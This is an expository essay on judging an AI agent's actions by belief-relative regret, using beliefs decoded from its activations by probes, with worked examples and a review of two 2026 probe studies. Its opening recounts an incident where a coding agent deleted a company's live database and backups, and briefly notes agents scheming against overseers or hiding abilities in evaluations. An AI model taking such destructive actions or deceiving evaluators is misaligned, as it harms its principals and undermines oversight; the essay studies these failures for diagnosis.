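# Testing whether an AI's actions are best for its principal given the beliefs decoded from its activations

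## Why judge an action by what the system believed

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf can harm that person because it had false beliefs about the situation, because it had accurate beliefs but chose badly, or because it was pursuing something other than the person's good. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, worry most about the last of these, but an observer who sees only the harm often cannot tell which cause produced it. One approach is to find out what the system believed when it acted, and then ask whether its action was the best one for that person given those beliefs. Researchers can now read some of a neural network's beliefs, or something close to beliefs, from the numbers it computes internally, so the question is now partly empirical.

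A recent accident shows the difficulty. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software serves car rental businesses. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. According to Crane, the head of PocketOS, a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted both the database and its backups (Tom's Hardware, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, 2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that Railway's interface required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

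Published descriptions of the event imply different causes. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, the agent acted "mistakenly" after "misinterpreting a routine task", which implies a false belief. TechSpot calls the model's decision-making "deranged", which suggests a poor decision, and Tom's Hardware describes the tool in its headline as going rogue, which suggests an aim of its own. These descriptions are probably just journalists' shorthand, but the deletion is consistent with all three explanations. The agent may have been sure that the volume held only test data. It may have suspected otherwise but given the risk absurdly little weight. Or it may have cared about finishing the task and not at all about the company's records.

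Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model. This fairly explains why one bad request did so much damage, since a confirmation step might have stopped it whatever the agent's reasons. But the choice of remedy also depends on why the agent made the request, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence, where the system is dangerous because it is good at what it does. Teaching an agent to keep track of where it is makes it safer if it deletes databases out of ignorance, but may make it more dangerous if it has the wrong aim. Jha and colleagues point out that greater awareness of its situation could help such an agent scheme against its overseers or hide its abilities during an evaluation.

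### Trying and succeeding

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, whom economists call the principal. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) gives the example of an estate agent who sells a house for a homeowner, the principal. An AI system's principal is the person or organization whose interests it ought to serve, so PocketOS was the principal in April.

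The definition of alignment that matters most here comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect because they don't know enough about the world, or foresee the side effect without realising that H would mind it. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, because alignment in this sense depends on motives rather than knowledge or ability.

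So an honest mistake is not misalignment on this definition. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for H, thinking H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant was trying to do whatever H wanted (philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "what H wants") but was wrong about what that was. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives the practical reason to care about this distinction. A system that intends to do what a person wants will still get things wrong, but "by mistake, rather than out of malice", which might rule out the most damaging behaviour.

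Under another definition, which Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, so the PocketOS deletion counts as misalignment whatever caused it. It matters little which definition we call alignment, but the narrower definition of misalignment has the advantage of separating out the failures that more knowledge would not fix.

It is also "extremely imprecise", as Christiano concedes, and this is a serious weakness. Nobody has a settled way to say what an AI system is trying to do. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to identify a system's motives with its training objective. His counterexample is that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, which most humans are plainly not trying to maximise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) comes close to making this mistake when it contrasts AI systems with employees. It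 argues that employees have desires of their own, whereas an artificial agent goes wrong only because its designers cannot fully state what they want, and that if they could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it in. But training a system on a correct objective does not settle what the system is trying to do, so one has to look for evidence in its behaviour.

### The best action under the beliefs

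Decision theory can make "trying" more exact. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is fairly likely, for example, might have a credence of 0.8 that it will rain. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is from someone's point of view, so we must always specify whose. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence that the outcome will occur.

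Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent like the one at PocketOS can either delete a volume at once or first ask a person. By the company's lights, deletion is worth 1 if the volume holds only test data, because the task gets done, and −1,000 if it holds live data. Asking is worth 0.5 either way, since it avoids the disaster and costs some time. If the agent's credence that the data are live is *q*, the expected utility of deleting is

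(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−1,000) = 1 − 1,001*q*.

If the system's credence that the data are live is 1 in 10,000, deleting has an expected value of about 0.90, which is better than asking. At a credence of 1 in 100, the expected value of deleting falls to about −9, and asking is far better. The two actions have equal expected value at a credence of roughly 1 in 2,000.

This gives a belief-relative standard for the agent's conduct. An action meets the standard if, of the actions available, it has the highest expected utility for the principal under the system's own beliefs. The standard is demanding, since an agent that thought the volume was *probably* test data would still fail it. Given that belief, it should have asked before deleting anything. The agent could have deleted the database and still done its best for the company only if it was wrong and very nearly certain. Christiano reasons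 similarly when he says that an aligned system would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges from its best guesses about how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the kind of agent that meets this standard. The agent shares the principal's payoffs, and in each possible state of the world it picks the option with the highest expected payoff according to its own probabilities in that state. In one example, such an agent declines a bet that its principal would have taken. The bet pays 0.1 if it rains and loses 0.9 if it does not. The agent's credence in rain is 0.6, so it expects to lose 0.3 and declines. The principal would have taken the bet because she considers the agent badly underconfident and is certain of rain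 whenever its credence is 0.6. Since the agent and principal want the same thing, the missed winnings come entirely from the agent's beliefs.

An agent's good intentions are not nearly enough to justify delegating a decision to it. Even if the agent shares her utilities, a principal who is to hand over every possible decision must trust its expectations completely, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* herself. A system could meet the belief-relative standard every time and still be too ill-informed to be worth using. The standard is for diagnosing actions after the fact, and someone deciding whether to deploy the system also needs to know how accurate it is.

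"The principal's utility" can mean either the principal's actual utility or the system's estimate of it. In the apples case, H actually prefers oranges, so buying apples fails the standard if outcomes are scored by H's actual utility. To agree with Christiano's verdict, the calculation has to score them by the assistant's estimate of H's utility. But this excuses too much if nothing constrains the estimate. A system that believed PocketOS would prefer to have no data would meet the standard by deleting all of it. It is therefore sensible to do the calculation both ways. If an action is best by the system's estimate but not by the principal's actual utility, the system was wrong about what the principal wanted, and one can then investigate why.

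The standard also agrees with Christiano in excusing mistakes that come from a lack of knowledge, but it does not excuse poor reasoning. He sets aside ability as well as knowledge, so a well-meaning system that reasons badly is still aligned in his sense, though it fails the belief-relative standard. The standard also assumes that a good decision is one that maximises expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats that assumption as part of a broader "preferentist" approach, along with the idea that aligning a system to a single principal means matching that principal's preferences. Herrmann and colleagues admit that real neural networks rarely behave as expected-utility maximisers, and may have preferences that are circular or change with the context. They keep the assumption as a benchmark, and it can be no more than that here. If an action falls short of the benchmark,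 a better one was available given the system's beliefs, but this does not show that the system was maximising something else.

### Why look inside the model

Applying the standard requires knowing what the system believed, and its behaviour does not settle this. With the invented numbers above, an agent that serves the company and has a credence of 1 in 10,000 that the data are live will delete the volume. An agent that cares only about finishing quickly will delete it at any credence, because it gives no weight to lost records. Observing many choices in varied circumstances would narrow the possibilities, but after an accident an investigator often has only one choice to explain.

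Asking the system what it believed gives only weak evidence in the cases that matter. "I thought it was the test volume" is what an honest agent would say after a mistake, but it is also the obvious excuse for an agent with something to hide. The answer can also be wrong without any deceit, because the process that produces a model's explanation may use different information from the process that made the choice.

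The remaining place to look for the system's belief is its internal computation. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers can train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some fact from these activations. In the database case, they might record activations from thousands of sessions, some on test volumes and some on live ones, and train a probe to tell which is which. For a new session, the probe might return a probability of 0.97 that the volume is live. A decoded belief is an output like this, taken as an estimate of what the model believes.

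*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which found that language models' internal beliefs were more accurate than the beliefs they stated, defines an internal belief as what a linear probe recovers from the activations that feed into the choice of action. It is debatable whether this should be called a belief. A linear probe is restricted to a weighted sum of the activations because, apart from a rescaling step, the parts of a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) also read the activations through weighted sums. Anything the probe finds is therefore in a form that the rest of the model can use directly.

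Poker is a clearer example of what a probe might find. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) treats a player's belief as a probability for each possible hidden state of the game, given everything seen so far. If a transformer keeps that distribution in its activations, even in a linearly transformed version, then some linear probe can recover the predictions that follow from it. Only experiments can show whether a transformer does keep it there.

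A probe may also pick up information that the model didn't use in making its choice. Researchers can test for this by steering, which means adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Suppose an agent is about to delete the volume, but stops to ask when researchers push its activations towards the pattern typical of live data. It is then much more plausible that the pattern works as a belief in the model's decision.

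### The check in outline

With these pieces, an investigator could in principle check any action. She uses probes to decode the system's belief from its activations at the moment of choice, which gives a probability for each way the situation might have been. She lists the actions that were open to the system, including modest ones such as asking or looking again, and the outcomes the system itself predicted for each. She then scores those outcomes by the principal's utility and weights them by the decoded probabilities. The belief-relative regret is the amount by which the best available action's score exceeds that of the chosen action. If it is zero, a mistaken belief is enough to account for the harm, although a system with another aim might have chosen the same action. If it is greater than zero and the inputs are right, a mistaken belief is not enough, and the explanation must include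 a poor decision or a rival aim, meaning an objective other than the principal's good. The check has no settled name, but it follows from Christiano's definition if "trying" means choosing what is best for the principal given the system's own beliefs.

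## The test written as a calculation

To run this check on an action, an investigator needs four inputs:

1. a belief *b*, which gives a probability *b*(*s*) to each state *s* that the world might have been in when the system acted;
2. the actions that were open to the system;
3. the outcome that the system expected from each action in each state;
4. a utility *U*, which gives a number to each outcome.

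Let *U*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of the outcome that the system expected from action *a* in state *s*. The expected utility of *a* under the belief *b* is then

E_b[*U*(*a*)] = the sum, over all states *s*, of *b*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*),

and the belief-relative regret of *a* is

*R*(*a*) = max over *a*′ of E_b[*U*(*a*′)] − E_b[*U*(*a*)].

The maximum runs over all available actions, including *a* itself, so *R* is never negative. The action passes the test if *R* is no greater than some small tolerance.

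### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's server, whose disk may be failing. The agent can upgrade the server now or back it up first. The company is the principal, and its utilities are as follows.

| | Disk healthy | Disk failing |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade now | 10 | −90 |
| Back up first | 6 | 4 |

Upgrading without a backup destroys the data if the disk is failing. Backing up first takes time, and if the disk is failing, the upgrade has to wait for a replacement, but the data survive. Each number combines what the agent expects to happen with how much the company would like or dislike it.

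If the agent's credence that the disk is failing is *p*, upgrading has an expected utility of 10 − 100*p* and backing up has 6 − 2*p*. At a credence of 0.10, upgrading has an expected utility of 0 and backing up has 5.8, so upgrading has a regret of 5.8. At 0.02, the values are 8 and 5.96, so upgrading is the best action. An agent that backed up at that credence would be more cautious than its beliefs warranted, with a regret of 2.04. The two expected utilities are equal at *p* = 4/98, or about 0.041. Upgrading is best below that credence, and backing up is best above it.

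The switch point depends only on how much the choice matters in each state. Upgrading is better by 4 if the disk is healthy, and backing up is better by 94 if it is failing, so the switch point is 4/(4 + 94), or 0.041. If we subtracted another 50 from both numbers in the right-hand column, because a failing disk is bad whatever the agent does, every regret would stay the same. So the investigator needs to know only the differences in value between actions, which are often easier to estimate than the value of a whole situation.

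She also takes the agent's belief as given. An agent with a credence of 0.02 passes if it upgrades, even if the server's error log warranted a much higher credence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical AI that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may think that questions burden the user, and a developer would want to know which before trying to fix it. Similarly, an agent that skips the backup may think the disk is almost certainly fine, or it may have a credence of 0.10 and care little about the data. Its regret is zero in the first case and 5.8 in the second.

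### How much regret to tolerate

A tolerance of zero would be too strict because language models usually choose their output partly at random, so even an agent that serves its principal well will sometimes take the slightly worse of two nearly equal options. Yamin and colleagues describe such agents with a model from economics, the perturbed utility maximiser, whose action probabilities maximise expected utility minus a penalty. One choice of penalty gives the logit model. In its simplest form, the odds of taking one action rather than another are *e* raised to the power of the difference in their expected utilities.

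For the server, this simplest form implies that an agent with a credence of 0.10 would upgrade about 3 times in 1,000. But the amount of noise is a free parameter. If the agent were ten times as noisy, it would upgrade about 36% of the time, and a regret of 5.8 would not be unusual. So the theory alone does not set a tolerance. Researchers can, however, give a language model the same decision repeatedly in fresh conversations and count how often it makes each choice, as Yamin and colleagues do. An upgrade that occurs in 3 of 1,000 reruns is probably a slip, but one that occurs in 900 needs another explanation.

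The tolerance also has to be in the same units as the utilities, since doubling every utility doubles every regret. With a tolerance of 1, a quarter of the utility the company loses from a needless backup, upgrading passes at credences up to about 0.051 and backing up passes at credences of about 0.031 or more. Either action passes between those credences, which seems right because the company has little reason to care which one the agent takes there.

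### Separating regret from bad luck

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.02 that the disk is failing, upgrades, and the disk turns out to be failing. The company is 94 worse off than if the agent had backed up, but upgrading was the best choice given what the agent believed. Now suppose its credence is 0.10, it upgrades anyway, and the disk is healthy. The company gets the best possible result, even though upgrading was a bad choice given that credence. Judging the agent by results would therefore fault it for the first choice and not for the second.

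Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a decomposition in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They start with the regret of an action in a known state, which is the utility of the best action in that state minus the utility of the action taken. For upgrading, this is 0 if the disk is healthy and 94 if it is failing. They then average the regret over the agent's belief and call the result the expected local regret. If the agent's credence that the disk is failing is 0.10, the expected local regret of upgrading is 0.1 × 94 = 9.4.

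This average compares the agent with someone who knows the state of the disk. It therefore includes a loss that the agent could not have avoided by choosing differently, and Okcu and colleagues split that part off by adding and subtracting the expected utility of the best single action under the belief:

expected local regret = *R* + *I*.

Here *R* is the belief-relative regret, which they call the belief-action gap, and *I* is the expected value of perfect information about the state. Someone who knew the state would upgrade a healthy disk and back up a failing one, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The best the agent can do without knowing is to back up, for 5.8. So *I* is 3.6, and the expected local regret of upgrading is 9.4 = 5.8 + 3.6. (The figure 9.4 turns up twice only because upgrading happens to have an expected utility of zero at this credence.)

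| Credence that the disk is failing | Action | Expected local regret | *R* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Upgrade now | 9.40 | 5.80 | 3.60 |
| 0.10 | Back up first | 3.60 | 0 | 3.60 |
| 0.02 | Upgrade now | 1.88 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 0.02 | Back up first | 3.92 | 2.04 | 1.88 |

*I* measures the company's loss from the agent's ignorance. At a given credence it is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the test uses only *R*. If the test used the expected local regret instead, with a tolerance of 1, every action would fail at any credence between about 0.011 and 0.75, even the best one.

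The value of perfect information is a much older idea than this test. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer, and describes how ecologists use it to decide when to stop monitoring and act. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* observes that information has value only if it might change the decision. In its example, a health policy is worth adopting if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes, so someone already sure that the number is above 500 gains nothing by learning it exactly.

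*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) calls the same quantity "irreducible regret" and proves that, with two actions, it is positive exactly when each action is strictly better in some state that the agent thinks possible. It also notes that the loss is not generally zero when the two actions are tied. With the server, *I* is highest at the tie, at a credence of 0.041, where it is about 3.8 even though both actions have a regret of zero.

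Researchers use the word "regret" for several of these quantities. *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) defines regret as the gap between a decision based on averages and a fully informed one, which for the server is *I*. It distinguishes this from the "counterfactual regret" of game theory, which weights a player's expected utility by the probability that the other players' strategies lead to the situation. The quantity closest to *R* is the "believed regret" in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), which is how much a player could gain by switching strategy, according to the player's own beliefs about where in the game they are.

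### When the agent could have found out more

The test ignores *I* altogether, but an agent that upgrades without looking at the disk can still fail it. If looking was easy, it was one of the available actions and belongs in the comparison.

Suppose the agent could also have run a diagnostic that reveals the state of the disk but lowers utility by 1. At a credence of 0.10, running it and then taking the best action has an expected utility of 9.4 − 1 = 8.4. Backing up without running it, which had a regret of zero before, now has a regret of 2.6. If the diagnostic lowered utility by 4, it would not be worth running, because perfect information raises expected utility by only 3.6. Ignorance therefore counts against a system when it could have learned more and doing so would have been worthwhile given its own beliefs. An investigator who leaves the diagnostic off the list of actions will miss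 this and can make a negligent agent look blameless.

A similar problem arises when the agent makes a series of decisions. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) studies agents that choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. For some beliefs, the optimal policy takes the action with the lower expected immediate reward, because what the agent learns from it can improve later choices. An investigator who scored only immediate reward would find regret in an agent that was acting optimally, so the utility of an action has to include the later rewards it makes possible. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria* divides believed regret into the part from the current decision and the part from the rest of the game.

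This makes the third input much harder to supply, since the investigator must now know what the system expected to do next. We can ignore this difficulty in the server example because the four payoffs already cover everything that follows.

### Whose utility

So far the calculation has used the company's actual utility. We could instead use the agent's estimate of the company's utility, or the agent's own utility, and the answer may change. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.10 that the disk is failing, and upgrades. It wrongly thinks the company would hardly mind losing the data, so it scores an upgrade on a failing disk at −10 instead of −90. The agent itself cares about finishing quickly, so its own utility is 10 for upgrading and 6 for backing up, whatever the state of the disk.

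| Utility inserted | Upgrade now | Back up first | Regret of upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's actual utility | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| The agent's estimate of the company's utility | 8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| The agent's own utility | 10 | 6 | 0 |

If we use the company's actual utility, we test whether the action was best for the company given what the agent believed about the disk. If we use the agent's estimate of that utility, we test whether the action was best for the company given everything the agent believed, including its beliefs about what the company wanted. If we use the agent's own utility, we test only whether the agent acted consistently with its own aims.

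Okcu and colleagues measure the last of these. They infer a value for each state from a language model's choices in a simple grid world, then compute *R* with those values. This is a reasonable way to study whether a model's decisions follow from its beliefs and preferences. But a system that pursued only a rival aim could have zero regret by this measure, so a low score is no evidence that the system serves its principal.

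Another danger in inferring a utility from behaviour is that any behaviour can be made to look rational if the utility may depend on what the agent has just observed. We can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. Yamin and colleagues point this out, and therefore allow the utility to depend only on the action and the true state.

When the system is mistaken about what the principal wants, as in Christiano's example of the apples and oranges, the version that fits the belief-relative definition is the one that uses the system's estimate. This follows from the formula, without a special exemption for this kind of error, if we treat the principal's wishes as one more thing the system is uncertain about. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this by representing the human's preferences as a parameter θ, which the human knows and the robot does not.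 The robot forms a belief about θ by watching what she does. A state then combines a fact about the world with a value of θ, and the system's goal is to do well by the human whatever θ turns out to be.

In the paper's example, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot watches her make two staples and concludes that θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1/3. It can now make 90 of either item, or 50 of each. The paper proves that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as though θ equaled its average, here 1/6. So it should make 90 staples, which have an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for the mixture and 15 for 90 paperclips.

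Suppose, going beyond the paper, that she actually prefers paperclips, with θ at 0.8, and made staples that day for some unrelated reason. The 90 staples are then worth 18 to her, and 90 paperclips would have been worth 72, so the robot's regret is 54 by her actual utility and zero by its estimate of her utility. The paper measures regret by comparing the robot with one that knows the true θ. This suits the paper's purpose of finding out how well the human has taught the robot, but it would count an honest mistake about her wishes against the robot.

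Treating the principal's wishes as uncertain also makes the estimate version stricter than it looks. If the agent in the server example thinks the company is equally likely to value an upgrade on a failing disk at −10 or at −90, the average is −50. At a credence of 0.10, upgrading then has an expected utility of 4, against 5.8 for backing up, so an agent that upgrades fails with a regret of 1.8. To pass with no tolerance, it would have to be at least 72.5% confident that the value is −10, so merely being unsure whether the data matter is not enough.

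Calculating regret with the company's actual utility is still worthwhile. If upgrading has a high regret under both the actual utility and the agent's estimate of it, a mistake about the company's wishes is not enough to explain the choice. An action can also fail the test under the estimate alone. For example, an agent might think the company hardly minds losing data, but back up anyway at a credence of 0.10. Backing up is best for the company, but it has a regret of 2.2 by the agent's estimate of the company's wishes. This agent does no harm, but we should not assume it is safe because it cares about the company.

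Yamin and colleagues developed tests that assume no particular utility, and applied them to language models making medical diagnoses. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about the patient, learning which action the model chose should not help someone who already has that probability predict the true diagnosis. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The researchers also tested whether the models' choices shifted consistently as the stated probability rose, and found a clear inconsistency in only one combination.

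These tests can help check whether a model bases its decisions on a particular probability, but they cannot replace the calculation of regret, because they require only that the choices make sense under some utility function. A system could pass both tests while deliberately ruling out every condition it thought likely and diagnosing every condition it thought unlikely.

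## Two experiments that carried out the calculation

Two studies from 2026 carried out the calculation with measured values. Both decoded a belief from a language model's activations at the moment of choice and compared the model's action with the best action under that belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, published in May by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, did this for simple games against an opponent. In October, Okcu and colleagues did it for a model finding its way through a small maze. Both studies report a belief-action gap, meaning that the models acted worse than their decoded beliefs allowed. The gap in the games is probably real, although the evidence for it depends less on the probe than it seems to. The size of the gap in the maze is much harder to interpret.

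### Games with something hidden

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B (sizes in billions of parameters). In the matrix games, the model and an opponent simultaneously choose A or B over many rounds. The prompt lists the history of play and the points for each combination of choices. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer. The models also played a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to three players and twenty cards, in which they could not see the other players' cards. Finally, they played The Chameleon, a party game in which all players but one know a secret word and try to identify the player who doesn't.

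The researchers set up the games, so they knew the hidden facts and could train probes to predict them. They used linear probes on the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt, just before the model named its action, and tested them on games the probes had not seen. They also asked each model the same questions in words. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer for four of the five hidden variables: the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by departing alone), another player's card, and the identity of the chameleon. Some of the verbal answers were barely better than always guessing the most common value. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had no trained probe and instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each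 candidate word.

This is a reason to check an action with probes rather than by questioning the model. The comparison slightly favours probes, though, because a probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled games and the model has to answer without that training.

### Playing the best response

The matrix games come closest to calculating regret. For each game, the researchers took the decoded probability that the opponent would play A, found the action with the highest expected number of points under it, and calculated what that action would earn against the opponent's real strategy. In about 95% of games, it would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the improvement available to someone who knew the opponent's strategy exactly, whereas Llama's own play got only 34.4% of the way from random to perfect play.

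This comparison scores both actions against the opponent's real strategy, whereas the regret *R* scores them under the decoded belief. Acting on that belief could therefore sometimes earn less than the model's own play.

The 95% also makes the models' play look worse than it was, because the researchers scored play by the probabilities a model gave to A and B. A model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still have earned slightly less than the best response, and so would have counted towards the 95%. The 34.4% is a better measure of how badly Llama played. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they scored only each model's most probable action.

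In many of these games, the belief made no difference to which action was best. In the paper's sample game, playing A earns the model 4.2 points if the opponent plays A and 4.4 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns 9.6 and 7.9. B is better whatever the opponent does, so choosing A has a regret between 3.5 and 5.4 under any belief. The researchers drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10, which makes A and B equally likely to be the better reply to each of the opponent's actions. The same reply should therefore be better against both actions in about half of all games.

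In the remaining games the best action depends on the belief, but often only on its rough value. Suppose we change the sample game so that B earns only 2.4 when the opponent plays B. Then B earns 5.4 more than A if the opponent plays A and 2.0 less if the opponent plays B, so B is the best action whenever the credence that the opponent will play A is above 2.0/7.4, or about 0.27. If a probe returned 0.4 when the model's real credence was 0.7, the calculation would still give the right action.

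This strengthens the evidence for the gap, because in half of the games no error in the probe could have produced it. It also makes the 96.2% weaker evidence about the probe, because in those games any belief would have produced the full improvement.

### Whose estimate did the probe recover?

A more basic doubt is whether the decoded belief was the model's. As a control, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw facts of the game, such as past actions and payoffs, without using the language model. It predicted the opponent's strategy, the variable behind the 95% figure, nearly as well as the probe did. This is unsurprising, because the obvious estimate of how often someone plays A is how often they have played it so far.

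So the model may never have formed an estimate. Its activations might contain only the opponent's individual past moves, and the probe might be counting them. In another of the study's experiments, probes could recover individual past moves from Llama's activations, most easily those from the first and last rounds and least easily those from the middle. But for the equilibrium and the opponent's type (where the prompt describes two possible kinds of opponent), the probe did well and the predictor working from raw facts did no better than chance, so the model had evidently done some of the inference itself. Nobody has shown this for the belief used in the payoff comparison.

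The researchers reply that their claim is about recoverable information. They call anything a linear probe recovers an internal belief, whether or not the model uses it, so the payoff comparison holds however the probe's output relates to the model's own computation. The information was present when the model chose, and it would have allowed much better play. They add that the same gap appears when they use the beliefs the models stated in words, which requires no probe.

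This is a good defence of the claim that the models waste information, but it is not enough to explain why a model acted badly. A clerk who has all the receipts in a drawer but has never added them up has no belief about the total. If an auditor assumes she knows the total, her decisions will look careless or dishonest when she didn't know it. The result for stated beliefs helps more, since a model that states an estimate has at least worked it out. But it did so to answer a question, and may not have done so when it was choosing how to act.

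Another result suggests that the models sometimes choose without the belief that the probe is meant to decode. The researchers made it progressively harder to infer the opponent's type. With the larger models, the probe identified the type more than 75% of the time when the two types differed only in how often they played each action. Accuracy fell below 65% when those frequencies also depended on the colour of the round, and was sometimes near chance when the model had to derive each type's behaviour from a payoff table. Yet in this last condition Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, more often than in the easiest condition. The researchers suggest that the models may have acted directly on the history and the payoffs, without representing the type. If so, computing regret from the decoded type would mean judging the models by a belief that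 did not affect their choices.

### Steering the belief, or stating it

Sobotka and colleagues tested the connection more directly by steering. They added the probe's weights to the activations to push a model towards believing, for example, that its opponent held a high card, then compared its play with its play when the opponent really held one. In the matrix games, steering moved the model's play towards the target in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. The figure was about 50% for gpt-oss in poker. The effect was also at chance level in The Chameleon, probably because the readout for secret words was so crude.

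The direction found by the probe therefore has only a small influence on what the models do. The models may hold the decoded belief and use it badly, or they may act on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures. The researchers count the second possibility as one way the gap could arise, since accurate information still fails to reach the decision. The difference is very important for the belief-relative test, because if the model acts on something else, the investigator has put the wrong belief into the formula.

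The researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. A model that plays no better when told the relevant probability seems to have trouble with the decision itself.

They found one such problem, a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. Listing B before A did not remove the bias, so it followed the letter and not the position. The bias leads to poor decisions, but it is not the kind of competing goal that worries people. An investigator who saw only a few of the poor choices could easily suspect such a goal, and renaming the options is an easy way to check.

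The beliefs also got worse as the games went on, judged by Bayes' rule, which fixes how much each observation should shift a belief. In one prompt, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the second type should therefore rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. The researchers correlated the shifts that the rule requires with the shifts in the decoded beliefs. The correlation had fallen below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two games. Llama's shifts were about the right size early on but too small later. These errors don't count as regret, because the test takes the system's belief as given.

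### The maze

An overlapping team had earlier run a simpler version of the check. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move to a goal square through grids of various sizes, with the whole grid written out in the prompt. They trained a probe to predict what occupied each cell, used its predictions to reconstruct the map the model seemed to have, and worked out the shortest route on that map. On average, 82.5% of all the model's moves, and 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, were optimal on the decoded map.

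The matches between mistakes and decoded maps don't show that more than half of the mistakes came from false beliefs, because some mistakes would match by luck. On open ground, two of the four possible moves often shorten the route. If the decoded map were what the model believed, the model's moves should also fit that map better than the real grid. In almost every condition they fitted it worse, with about 87% of moves optimal on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest this happened because they forced each blurred map to yield a single position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real grid. Their explanation may be right, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to fit.

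Okcu and colleagues used the same model in a fixed 9-by-9 grid, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. The prompt again showed everything, including whether the agent had the key. For each of the 3,194 decisions they analysed, they recorded the move the model chose after reasoning in text and the move it gave when made to answer at once.

To decode the model's belief, the researchers trained separate probes for the agent's location, the key and the door. The probes read the last three tokens of the prompt or, after reasoning, the last three tokens of the reasoning. The researchers multiplied the three outputs to get a probability for each of the maze's 142 possible states. On the fifth of the states held out of training, the key and door probes were right every time before reasoning and about 89% of the time afterwards. The location probe identified the exact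 cell only 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, although before reasoning it was within one step of the right cell 95.5% of the time.

They estimated the utilities with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from its choices. They gave each state a value computed from the model's average activations in that state, and scored a move by the value of the state it led to. They then adjusted the values until high-scoring moves were the ones the model tended to choose. They did this separately for choices made before and after reasoning.

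The results, averaged over decisions, were as follows. Entropy measures how spread out the decoded belief is.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | Held-out states, before reasoning | Held-out states, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-relative regret *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
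| Expected local regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

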